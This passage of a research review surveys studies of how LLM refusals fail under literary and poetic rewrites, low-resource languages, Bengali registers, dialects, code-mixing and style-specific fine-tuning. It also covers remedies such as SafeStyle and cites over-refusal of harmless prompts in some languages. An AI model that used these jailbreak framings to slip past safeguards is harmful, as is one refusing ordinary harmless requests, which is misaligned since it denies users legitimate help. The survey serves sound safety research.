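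The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) uses wording much further from ordinary requests. It rewrites harmful requests from an established safety test in five literary or scholarly forms. Across 31 models, the direct requests drew harmful answers 3.84% of the time and the rewrites about 55%, ranging from 37% for the least effective form to 65% for the most effective. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that harmful requests in verse drew harmful answers 62% of the time, averaged over 25 models.

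Anthropic's models gave harmful answers to 17% of the humanities rewrites, MiniMax's to 29%, and OpenAI's and Qwen's both to around 42%. Several other providers' models were above 65%. Individual models ranged from 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

A provider's average depends on which of its models the researchers included. OpenAI's average includes GPT-5.4 Mini, at 22.5%, and the open model gpt-oss-20b, at 59.5%. Newer or larger models from the same company weren't always safer. GPT-5.4 scored 30.2%, higher than GPT-5.4 Mini, and Grok 4.20 scored 77.2%, compared with 54.2% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

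The jump from 4% to 55% can't be attributed to register, because the rewrites change the task as well as the wording. They ask the model to interpret a text, and the harmful answer emerges as part of the interpretation. Galisai and colleagues designed the rewrites to exploit both weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described in 2023. The unfamiliar language tests mismatched generalisation, and the interpretive task creates competing objectives because doing it well also produces the harmful content.

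Separating the effect of the interpretive task from that of the literary language would take at least two more conditions, neither of which the benchmark has. One would attach the same task to a plainly worded request, and the other would use the literary language without any task. If refusal failed nearly as often on the plain request with the task as on the full rewrite, the task would account for most of the rewrite's effect, and register distance would explain little of it.

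All five kinds of rewrite are remote from everyday requests, but some are surely more remote than others, so comparing them could have partly tested the distance hypothesis. Galisai and colleagues didn't measure those distances. Each rewrite also has its own interpretive task, so even a perfect correlation with distance would leave the cause unclear. The judge models had instructions to label uncertain cases unsafe, which probably raises the rates of unsafe responses somewhat but is unlikely to account for a gap of 51 points.

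### Rewordings that don't weaken refusal

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested whether one wording gives a fair estimate of how a model behaves, whereas the studies above looked mainly for changes that make models less safe. They sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five versions: the original, a paraphrase, an indirect question, a Chinese translation and a mixture of English and Chinese. Each model answered each version once, with randomness turned off.

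No reworded version consistently led to more harmful answers than the original. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original were statistically significant. Five of those showed fewer harmful answers, and the sixth showed more, for GPT-4o mini with the Chinese translation. Neither of the two English rewordings significantly increased harmful answers. The comparisons had limited statistical power, so small effects may have gone undetected.

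Indirect wording often reduced harmful compliance. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 18.9% to 6.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 14.9% to 7.3%. Gemini also refused fewer of the indirect requests (61.6%, compared with 71.4% of the originals), so it answered more often but gave fewer harmful answers. One reason is that the rewriting softened some requests. The judge model rated only 82.4% of the indirect versions as keeping the original intent, compared with 91.9% of the paraphrases.

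Wording still mattered for particular requests. Between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording and a harmful one in at least one other version. To check whether this was chance, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times, and none of the 370 requests went from a safe answer to a harmful one. In a similar check on 250 harmless prompts, rewording also caused new refusals for 6% to 18% of them.

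A single distance for a whole set of prompts can't capture these changes in individual requests. A distance score for each prompt might do better, but it would have to predict which requests a given wording affects, not just which wordings are unusual.

Other evidence on indirect wording conflicts with this. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that in eight attempts per request, Gemma 4 31B answered 53% of harmful requests at least once when they were worded indirectly and 2% when they were worded bluntly. The conflict may come from differences in the models, the number of attempts or how indirect the wording was.

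A test on scientific misconduct suggests that refusal depends partly on how explicit a request is. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) gave eight models requests for help with practices such as fabrication and plagiarism, written at four levels of explicitness. On average, the models refused 85% of the most explicit requests but only 33% of the most covert. When asked separately whether fulfilling the covert requests would be misconduct, the same models recognised it in 91% of cases. They could therefore recognise the misconduct in most of the covert requests they failed to refuse, although they may not have done so while writing their answers.

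They then changed one feature of a request at a time and kept 116 rewrites that passed their checks:

| Change | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the act is acceptable instead of asking for help with it | 52% | 88% |
| States the facts that the user wants to hide | 49% | 65% |
| States the user's personal motive | 55% | 63% |
| Replaces a misleading goal with improving the document | 44% | 41% |

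The last result rests on only 13 requests and could be chance. The others show that rewording can strengthen refusal substantially. The first row contrasts with the earlier grammatical experiments, where questions weakened refusal. It also involves turning an instruction into a question, but this question calls for a judgement, and an honest answer is that the act is wrong. The kind of answer a question calls for can evidently matter more than its grammatical form.

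Claims of authority don't have a consistent effect either. In the Bengali study by Islam and colleagues, English prompts that claimed institutional authority had a slightly higher strict harmful rate than direct ones. But *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more when a prefix attributed the request to a lawyer or a supreme court.

That study also reworded the prefixes while keeping their length, style and claim the same. In one category of 200 English requests, Llama refused 11 with one wording of the lawyer prefix and 12 with the other, but Apertus's refusals rose from 34 to 57. Both wordings produced far more refusals than no prefix. The claim determined the direction of the effect, and for some models the wording strongly affected its size.

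### How well the studies isolate wording

| Study | Attempts behind the main figure | What else changes | Harmless requests in the same wordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klerings and colleagues | 10 per form | Small shifts in meaning, especially with tense and conditionals | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1 per version | Language in two versions; some indirect versions are milder | Yes, but on different topics |
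| Meguimtsop and Acuna | 1 per version | The task in one rewrite; the information given in others | No |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 20 | Question form along with tense; history instead of instructions | No |
| Panda and Rai | Apparently 11, one per style | Emotional appeals, length and sometimes grammar | No |
| Galisai and colleagues | 1 per rewrite | An interpretive task, length and literary framing | No |

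The grammatical study deserves the most weight because it gives every form the same number of attempts and tests harmless requests in the same forms. Its main weakness is that it reports no check by independent annotators that each version was equally harmful. Zhou and colleagues checked intent with a judge model and found much smaller effects. Both results can be right, because Zhou and colleagues used different models and rewordings and allowed one attempt instead of ten.

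The biggest increases come from designs that allow many attempts or change the task, so they are poor evidence about register. They still matter to developers, because a determined user can do both. None of the six studies compares everyday registers such as chat, news and legal prose while keeping the task fixed, which is the most important comparison for testing the distance hypothesis.

### Newer models

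These studies measured refusals only in models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The grammatical study used open models such as Llama 3.3 and Olmo 3, and Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. The most recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, appear in the humanities benchmark and the misconduct study.

Those systems differed widely, so current models may not behave like the average in any of these papers. GPT-4o still helped with 72.5% of the requests it had recognised as misconduct, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of those it had recognised. There is little evidence about newer models. Meguimtsop and Acuna used Claude Fable 5.1 to write their one-feature variations, and its safeguards blocked 40 of the 200 rewrites. This shows some caution about misconduct requests, but not whether the model itself would still refuse them if they were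 reworded.

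## Does refusal weaken in low-resource languages and dialects?

Many models still answer harmful requests more often in low-resource languages than in English. In tests from 2026, the gap ranges from about 2 percentage points in some models to 30 in another. It is hard to measure because models also understand these languages less well. Changing the language of a request is different from changing its register, but it tests mismatched generalisation by moving the request much further from the mostly English safety data than any rewording in English would.

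### The first findings

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and labelled GPT-4's answers by hand. GPT-4 complied with 1% of the requests in English, but with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. The rate was between 1% and 13% in the other eight languages, for which more text is available.

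The paper's best-known figure, 79%, counts a request as a failure if GPT-4 complied in any of the four low-resource languages, and no single language came close to that rate. The same method gives 22% for mid-resource languages and 11% for high-resource ones. Those groups also had four languages each, so extra attempts don't explain the difference.

A low rate of harmful answers didn't always mean that GPT-4 had refused. It refused only 5% of the requests in Hmong, compared with 17% in Zulu. Two-thirds of its answers to the Hmong requests were neither harmful nor refusals, and often it only identified the language or translated the request into English.

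Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, reduced the problem of poor translation by having native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. They classified a language by its share of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages: over 1% was high-resource and under 0.1% was low-resource. The table gives the share of unsafe answers:

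| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

GPT-4's rate in Bengali was 13% in both studies, although they used different requests and translation methods. Yet Yong and colleagues classed Bengali as mid-resource, while Deng and colleagues classed it as low-resource and noted that it has 285 million native speakers. Resource level is therefore a coarse label for the amount of text available, not the number of speakers.

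Both teams attributed the gap to safety training that had concentrated on English. Yong and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown how refusal failed but not why. At least four explanations are possible, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What happens | What tests should find |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safety examples | The model understands the request but hasn't learned to refuse in that language | More harmful answers, with harmless requests answered as well as before |
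| Weak comprehension | The model misunderstands the request | Fewer refusals, and fewer useful answers to any request |
| Cultural vocabulary | The model doesn't recognise the local name or setting of a harm | A similar gap in English when requests use local names |
| Implied purpose | The model takes the wording as a sign of a legitimate task | Differences between registers of one language |

### Where the gap stands in 2026

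The best recent evidence on African languages is from Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*. They took 100 harmful requests from an established English test set and produced versions in seven African languages, with native speakers correcting machine translations. A judge model labelled each answer as harmful, a refusal or a deflection, meaning an answer that was neither. The table covers eight models and averages the published rates over the seven languages:

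| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Deflected, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 18% | 9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32% | 17% |

Translation raised harmful compliance in every model except Grok 4.3. The increase was 12 points in GPT-4o and 2 points in the newer GPT-5.2. English results predicted results in the other languages poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same rate in English, but Haiku's was seven times as high in the African languages.

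The average over these eight models also rises as the amount of available text falls. It is 3% in English, 6% in Swahili, 10% in Amharic, 11% in Hausa, 13% in isiXhosa, 16% in both Chichewa and Igbo, and 22% in Yoruba. This order matches Akinode and colleagues' ranking of the languages by resources, with Swahili at the top and Chichewa, Igbo and Yoruba at the bottom. Haiku contributes much of the rise, so the pattern is less clear within individual models.

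Akinode and colleagues conclude that African languages mainly increase deflection and don't consistently increase harmful answers. They base this on results from 16 models, pooling the translated requests with two sets of requests about African settings. Between English and African languages, harmful answers rise only from 16% to 17%, while refusals fall from 78% to 63% and deflections rise from 6% to 20%. Pooling hides much of the effect of translation because, even in English, models answer more of the requests about African settings.

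Results in Indian languages depend even more on the model. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Qwen3 32B refused 81% of harmful prompts in English but 64% in Kannada, whereas Gemma 3 27B refused 72% in English and 93% in Kannada. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, refused 77% to 82% across English and four Indian languages. In the pooled African results, a newer Qwen model also refused less than in English, and Gemma 3 27B again refused more.

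Resource level doesn't explain every gap. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested two models and found that safeguards against jailbreaking were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of text, were among the languages with the worst results, along with Swahili. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories, so the gap for a single language can vary between models.

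Developers' published results include less evidence on low-resource languages. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. None of these seven languages is low-resource. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that output quality varies by language. It also reports that these models gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, so newer models don't always refuse more reliably.

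### How much is weak comprehension?

Harmless requests help to separate poor refusal from poor understanding. Akinode and colleagues translated 100 of them, written to resemble the harmful ones, into the same languages. The table averages the results of eight models, a slightly different group from the one above, over six African languages:

| | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 6% | 16% |
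| Harmless requests answered | 40% | 33% |
| Harmless requests refused | 48% | 40% |
| Harmless requests deflected | 13% | 28% |

Models answered more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Weak comprehension can explain the drop in answers to harmless requests, but by itself it should have reduced answers to harmful requests too. Greater permissiveness alone doesn't fit either, because the models would then have answered more harmless requests. The most natural reading is that comprehension and refusal both got worse, and that missing safety examples are at least a plausible cause of the weaker refusal.

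A refusal rate of nearly half for harmless requests in English is puzzlingly high. Some of the requests may not look harmless, or the judge may have been too quick to label answers as refusals. The judge's errors would affect the comparison between languages only if they differed from one language to another.

Deflection is also an imperfect measure of incomprehension. Models deflected 13% of harmless English requests, which they surely understood, and Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of harmful ones. Some of these answers probably offered a safer alternative. The increase in deflection from one language to another is therefore more informative than the rate in a single language.

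Human checks suggest that the judge model's rates of harmful answers may be too low. Native speakers labelled five models' answers to 50 harmful prompts in six African languages, and rated 26% of GPT-5.2's answers as harmful, while the judge rated 9% of its answers as harmful across the whole benchmark. The 50 prompts may have been harder than average, but the judge agreed with the human labels only 65% of the time overall, from 80% in Swahili to 57% in Amharic.

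Amharic has about as many resources as Hausa, but the native speakers labelled 63% of the Amharic answers as deflections, compared with 10% of the Hausa ones. Akinode and colleagues suspect that the cause is the Ge'ez script, which models break into many more tokens than Latin script. If so, the amount of text in a language isn't enough to predict how well a model will understand a request.

Poor understanding can make a model look safe. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 refused many English prompts but none in Yoruba. The low rates of harm measured in Yoruba often reflected incomprehension, even for Aya 101, whose training deliberately included Yoruba. *AfriGuard* likewise concludes that safety and language proficiency are so closely connected that tests may overestimate a model's ability to refuse.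 Translation errors can also make a model look safe. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that simply translating prompts into four African languages no longer reliably bypassed safeguards, but that poor machine translation partly explained the low rates of harmful responses in some of its tests.

Refusing more often doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, found more refusals and ambiguous answers in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, and a Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Gemma's high refusal rate in Kannada could be similar over-refusal.

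### Local names and settings

Akinode and colleagues also adapted the 100 harmful requests to African settings, for example by replacing the names of places and institutions. They tested the adapted requests in English as well as in the African languages, so it is possible to compare the effect of the setting with the effect of the language. These are average harmful compliance rates for the eight models in the first TukaBench table:

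| | English | Seven African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 3% | 13% |
| Requests adapted to African settings | 15% | 19% |

Changing the setting alone raised the rate by 12 points, slightly more than translation alone did. Translating the adapted requests then added only 4 points. Much of an apparent language gap could therefore come from how models handle unfamiliar places, institutions and kinds of harm, a problem that could also occur in English.

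The comparison is confounded because the adapted requests add content and aren't equivalent to the originals. In one published example, a request for a guide became a question about what schools in a particular country do, which is a different task and may be less harmful to answer. A stricter test would change only the names in each sentence.

### Three registers of Bengali

Most tests in other languages use one version of each request. The BanglaSafe benchmark, from Islam and colleagues, uses several registers of Bengali, which makes it the closest test so far of whether register matters within a language. Its 879 prompts cover 17 kinds of harm, each tied to a Bangladeshi law or a documented source, and over half refer to a specific real incident. Most of the prompts come from 114 cases, each written in all five of the benchmark's conditions. Islam and colleagues sent every prompt to 18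 models and collected 15,822 answers.

In the table, the loose rate counts answers that are at least partly harmful, and the strict rate counts only those with usable specifics.

| Condition | Framing | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct English | A plain question | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| Institutional English | A researcher at an institution | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Formal Bengali | A newspaper investigation | 63.3% | 13.5% |
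| Colloquial Bengali mixed with English | A plea for help to a friend or in an emergency | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Institutional Bengali | An official of a named organisation | 55.7% | 14.0% |

The loose rate was higher in formal than in colloquial Bengali for 17 of the 18 models. The exception, TigerLLM-1B, gave few harmful answers in either. The strict rate was also nearly twice as high in formal Bengali, so the difference doesn't depend on how one counts partial answers.

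The comparison with English depends on whether the strict or loose rate is used. Formal Bengali raised the loose rate by 13 points but lowered the strict rate by 5. Half of the answers to formal prompts were only partly harmful. All three Bengali conditions had lower strict rates than either English condition. Models may know fewer specifics in Bengali, or an article may be a less natural place for specifics. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

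Islam and colleagues conclude that how someone writes a harmful request in Bengali matters more than whether it is in Bengali at all. That holds for the averages, but it is misleading for several individual models. The table gives loose rates for five of them:

| Model | Direct English | Formal Bengali | Colloquial Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 87.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18.5% | 90.8% | 68.4% |
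| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5% | 37.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.2% | 83.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90.8% | 86.8% | 70.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 26B refused most of the English requests but few of the Bengali ones in either register. Moving from English to colloquial Bengali raised their compliance by roughly 50 to 55 points, while the two Bengali registers differed by only about 20. Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B already answered most of the English requests, so a change of language could hardly raise their compliance, and colloquial Bengali lowered it. These opposite changes cancel out in an average over all the models.

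The design also lacks an English prompt worded as a newspaper investigation. Going from direct English to formal Bengali changes both the language and the apparent task. If an English newspaper prompt also drew many partial answers, much of the 13-point rise would be due to the journalistic framing rather than to Bengali.

### Did models take the prompts for journalism?

Islam and colleagues argue that models treat the formal prompts as assignments to write a news article, so they put the harmful information in the article. One of the researchers examined 200 at least partly harmful answers to formal prompts and found that 194 used a newspaper format, with features such as invented bylines, section headings and quotations from experts.

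This is good evidence about the form of those answers, but weaker evidence about why the models gave them. The sample came from the five models and five kinds of harm with the highest rates, and contained no refusals or harmless answers. If models also used a newspaper format for articles that discussed only laws and institutions, the format alone wouldn't explain the harm. A second reader and a sample of safe answers would help test the argument.

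The published examples suggest that the user's stated purpose explains at least part of the difference in refusals. In one pair, which Islam and colleagues present as identical in content, Grok 4.3 answered the formal prompt and refused the colloquial one. Its answer describes the user's stated goal of raising awareness as legitimate, but the colloquial prompt states no such goal. If the formal prompt gave a reason for asking, the model may have responded to that reason rather than to the grammar.

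The personal framing of the colloquial prompts could also have made models more cautious. Someone who asks a friend how a crime works might want to commit it, whereas a newspaper can describe the same crime to warn people. The simple distance hypothesis would predict safer responses to colloquial Bengali only if the safety data were closer to chat than to news, which BanglaSafe doesn't measure.

### The missing words

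To check whether safety data lack the harms in their benchmark, Islam and colleagues also searched 12 open English safety datasets, with 80,587 prompts in total, for 20 terms connected with harms in Bangladesh. Among the 240 combinations of dataset and term, the only match was "dowry", in a prompt unrelated to Bangladesh. The datasets mention methamphetamine 290 times but never "yaba", the local name for pills that contain it. They mention Bangladesh twice and India 85 times.

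These numbers show how little the datasets cover local harms, but not what any of the 18 models learned from. Ten of the 12 datasets are test sets, which developers use to evaluate models. The other two, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, contain training examples and supply about 65% of the prompts. Islam and colleagues didn't have the models' own safety data, and they acknowledge that the audit doesn't establish a cause.

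Missing words also can't explain the difference between formal and colloquial Bengali, because the prompts in both registers use the same terms for the same local harms. Islam and colleagues accept this, so they add the argument about journalism. Cultural vocabulary might still explain why refusal is weak in every condition. The 50.4% loose rate for direct English fits this, since those prompts also concern harms specific to Bangladesh, but there is no matched set of ordinary English requests for comparison.

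Naming a real incident changed the loose rate by less than 1 point on average, but raised it by 29 points for communal violence and lowered it by 16 for burn attacks. Islam and colleagues suggest that naming a real case makes questions about organised harm look like investigation, but draws attention to the victim in questions about other kinds of harm. Their explanation is a guess from the pattern, but it is another sign that local detail can change a request's apparent purpose as well as its vocabulary.

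### Mixing languages

People who speak several languages often switch between them within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a review of language models that handle mixed text, reports that models often comply with harmful mixed-language requests that they would refuse in English. It would also be useful to compare mixed requests with requests written entirely in the low-resource language, because adding English may make a request easier to understand.

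Akinode and colleagues tested this with 343 requests about African settings, written either in African languages alone or mixed with English. Models deflected the mixed versions less often. Average harmful compliance also fell, by 1 to 8 points in each of the six models with published results, so refusals increased, by about 6 points in Grok 4.3 and 23 in Claude Haiku 4.5. This would fit with weak comprehension having prevented some refusals. The effect varied by language. DeepSeek 3.2 gave harmful answers to the mixed versions more often in Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, and less often in the other languages.

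Refusal probably also depends on which parts of a prompt are translated. If the word that reveals the harm stays in English, it may still trigger refusal. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that most earlier studies translated the whole prompt, which changes the language of the instruction and the harmful content together. It translates the two separately, so it could show which one refusal depends on.

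Separate safety filters can also miss harm in mixed text. *Going PLACES* (2026) studied image-generator prompts that mix English with other languages, and translated the other parts into English for comparison. The ShieldGemma filter labelled 2.13% of the prompts unsafe in English but safe in the original mixture. The share is small partly because the filter labelled over 90% of the prompts safe in either form. The filter only labels prompts, so this result isn't direct evidence of how a chatbot would respond.

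### Dialects

Dialects are a useful test because they can differ greatly from the standard language in grammar and vocabulary without suggesting a different purpose, but there is little evidence about harmful requests in English dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that the odds of refusal were 99.88% lower for prompts written in African American English or Singaporean English than for prompts in which users stated their identity.

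That figure may be less dramatic than it looks, because stating an identity was itself a strong trigger for refusal. Saying "I am Black" increased the odds of refusal by 400%. The questions also seem to have been about sensitive topics, such as politics and religion, on which refusing is often a mistake, so near-zero refusal may simply mean that speakers of these dialects got ordinary answers. A test of harmful compliance would need matched harmful requests in a dialect and in standard English, with no mention of identity in either.

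Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, translated 50 harmful requests into classical Chinese, Shanghainese and Cantonese and sent them to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner. With translation alone, harmful compliance was 8% or less for every combination of model and variety, so an unfamiliar variety did not by itself defeat refusal.

Even the highest rate is only four answers out of 50, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 19%, so the test could have missed a modest increase. Xu's scoring also gives low marks to both refusals and answers that miss the point, so some of the apparent safety could be misunderstanding. That seems less likely here than in Yoruba, because all three varieties are related to Mandarin, which both models handle well. The models' safety training in Mandarin may also have carried over to these varieties, which would make them closer to the safety data than they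 look.

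## Does the make-up of training data cause the failures?

The make-up of training data at least partly causes the failures. When Klerings and colleagues retrained a model with safety examples in varied grammatical forms, most of its weakness to reworded requests disappeared. But other experiments show that models also comply more with harmful requests written in styles common in ordinary instruction data. The simple distance hypothesis doesn't predict this, because those styles are familiar to the model.

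### The grammar of post-training data

Klerings and colleagues counted commands and questions in the open post-training data of three model families, classifying the last sentence of each English prompt. The table gives the share of commands at each stage of post-training:

| Family | Imitating example answers | Learning from preferences | Learning from rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 87% | 81% | 84% |
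| Apertus | 59% | 81% | no such set |
| Tulu 3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |

Nearly all the prompts (96% to 97%) were in the active voice. This count covers data the models learned from, whereas the Bengali audit searched open safety datasets. The count fits the grammar study's finding that all 16 models refused commands more reliably than conditionals.

The safety data in Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 fits this explanation less well, because it is split more evenly between commands and questions than the rest of the training data. Klerings and colleagues argue that the many commands elsewhere in the data outweigh the safety examples. If so, refusal depends on the instruction data as well as the safety data, and measuring distance from the safety data alone would miss part of the cause.

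The differences between families don't follow the counts either. Apertus 8B had the largest rise in failures of all 16 models, although the Apertus imitation-stage data has the smallest share of commands in the table. The counts also don't separate out conditionals, the form that weakened refusal most.

In Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, the gap between grammatical forms already existed after the imitation stage, and later stages widened it for some forms and narrowed it for others. Klerings and colleagues therefore tested the cause by repeating the imitation stage with different safety examples.

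### Retraining with varied safety examples

They started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only been pretrained, and trained three copies on a tenth of the Tulu-SFT-Mix. One copy saw no safety examples, another saw only safety examples worded as commands, and the third saw safety examples in varied grammatical forms. Safety examples made up 1% of the data instead of the usual 10%, because models that skip the later preference stage are more prone to over-refusal.

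The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests drew at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. The last column is the rate without safety examples minus the commands-only rate, which shows how far the protection learned from commands transferred to each form.

| Form | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied grammar | Protection from commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% | 38 points |
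| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% | 36 points |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% | 31 points |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% | 28 points |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% | 27 points |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% | 22 points |
| Abstract nouns | 68% | 56% | 10% | 12 points |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% | 5 points |

Commands gained 38 points of protection and conditionals only 5. Because the starting failure rates differ, it is also useful to measure protection as a share of the original failures. Learning from commands removed all the failures on commands, 81% of those on statements, between a third and a half of those on questions, 18% on requests built around abstract nouns, and 6% on conditionals.

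Varied examples cut the conditional rate from 85% to 8%, and the average over all eight forms from 41% to 12%. Mismatched generalisation predicts this result, which is much stronger evidence of a cause than the counts.

However, the varied examples also raised harmful compliance with commands from 0% to 23%, the highest rate of any form in that copy. Klerings and colleagues suggest this happened because the copy was trained on fewer safety examples worded as commands, while most of its ordinary instructions were still commands. They think the problem might shrink with more training data, since they used only a tenth of the original set.

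Without any safety examples (first column), the model already failed on 90% of conditionals but only 38% of commands. The grammar of the safety data can't have caused that 52-point gap. Llama may have picked up some refusals from its pretraining text, or harmful intent may be easier to recognise in a command. Training on commands alone widened the gap to 85 points, so the experiment shows that one-sided safety data makes an existing problem worse.

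The commands-only copy is also an extreme case, because the real safety data in Tulu 3 contains a fair number of questions. The same Llama model, with the same instructions, reworded both the safety examples and the test requests, so the third copy was tested on forms that were in its training data. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on new forms.

### When familiar wording weakens refusal

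The 23% rate for commands suggests that ordinary instruction data can weaken refusal. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *When Style Breaks Safety*. They noticed that most requests in safety tests combine a subject with an ordinary instruction pattern. In the harmless request "create a list of healthy snacks", the pattern is "create a list of" and the subject is "healthy snacks".

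In one study, GPT-4o reduced each of 2,134 harmful requests from seven test sets to its harmful core, using only words from the original. Thirty-six models then received both versions. In 32 of them, the full request drew harmful answers more often than the core alone. Mistral models showed the largest increases, while Llama and Gemma models showed small increases or decreases. Two other judge models gave similar results.

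This comparison changes more than style. A bare phrase isn't clearly a request, so a model may respond with a definition or ask what the user wants. In some of the published examples, the shortened version also leaves out a demand for detailed instructions. Some of the increase may therefore come from making the request clearer or more specific.

Xiao and colleagues searched the OLMo models' instruction data for two-word sequences from the patterns to see whether familiarity mattered. Sequences from patterns that had led to harmful answers were more common there than sequences from patterns that hadn't. This is only a correlation, and it covers one model family.

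A smaller test with 50 harmful subjects points partly the other way. Xiao and colleagues added six standard patterns to each subject and averaged the change in harmful compliance over the 36 models. Asking for a list raised compliance by 1.5 points, a legal document by 5.1 and a news story by 13.4. Asking for Shakespearean English raised it by 28.7 points, even though it must be much rarer than lists in instruction data, so familiarity with a pattern can't explain the ranking by itself.

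These patterns also specify the register of the answer, not the request. "Write a news story about watering tomatoes" is a command and has none of the grammar of a news story. Asking for a news story would therefore barely change a distance calculated from the prompt's grammar.

### Training a model on one style

Xiao and colleagues then tested whether exposure to a style causes the problem. They rewrote 1,000 harmless instructions all as requests for lists, or all as requests for poems. Other versions kept the original mixture of styles or removed the style. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already refused harmful requests, on each version separately and tested it on harmful requests in every style.

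Models complied with harmful requests more often after every kind of training, even though the training examples were harmless. Compliance rose most when the requests had the same style as those examples, so a model trained on poems became especially likely to write a harmful poem when asked. Training on lists caused the largest rise overall and also weakened refusal in other styles, while training on the original mixture caused the smallest. Mixing in instructions with no particular style reduced the effect. The pattern was the same for news stories and legal documents.

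Whether the style came at the start or the end of an instruction made little difference. After the model was trained on lists, harmful requests for lists succeeded more often, even when their wording differed from the training examples. The rise was much smaller for requests that shared only an opening word with the training examples and didn't ask for a list. The model had apparently associated compliance more with the kind of answer requested than with exact wording. Counting shared words would therefore miss some of the relevant similarity.

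### Why one distance isn't enough

These results suggest that closeness to the instruction data increases harmful compliance, an effect the distance hypothesis leaves out. Relative distance, a wording's distance from the safety data minus its distance from the instruction data, could account for both datasets.

Suppose one wording is 3 units from the safety data and 1 unit from the instruction data, while another is 5 units from both. Distance from the safety data predicts that the second wording will weaken refusal more. Relative distance is 2 for the first wording (3 − 1) and 0 for the second (5 − 5), so it predicts that the first will weaken refusal more.

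Relative distance can explain why commands became the weakest form in the retrained Llama copy with varied safety examples. Its ordinary instructions were mostly commands but its safety examples no longer were, so commands were closer to the instruction data than to the safety data. However, relative distance explains the results poorly, and less well than ordinary distance, for the copy whose safety examples were all commands. Conditionals were far from both sets of data, so their relative distance was near zero, yet they had a failure rate of 85%.

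Subtracting one distance from the other may therefore discard useful information. A study could instead enter the two distances as separate predictors and estimate the weight of each.

### Matching safety examples to the style

Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy called SafeStyle. When developers train a model on new instructions, they add a few safety examples in the same style. With legal training data, for example, they would add harmful requests for legal documents, each paired with a refusal. The tests used 50 safety examples alongside 10,000 ordinary instructions.

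The table shows results for news and legal documents, the two styles closest to everyday registers. Each figure is the percentage-point change in harmful compliance after training, for harmful requests written in the style of the training data.

| Model and style | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Matched safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, news | +39.7 | +22.6 | −6.0 |
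| Qwen 2.5 3B, legal | +70.5 | +44.5 | −6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
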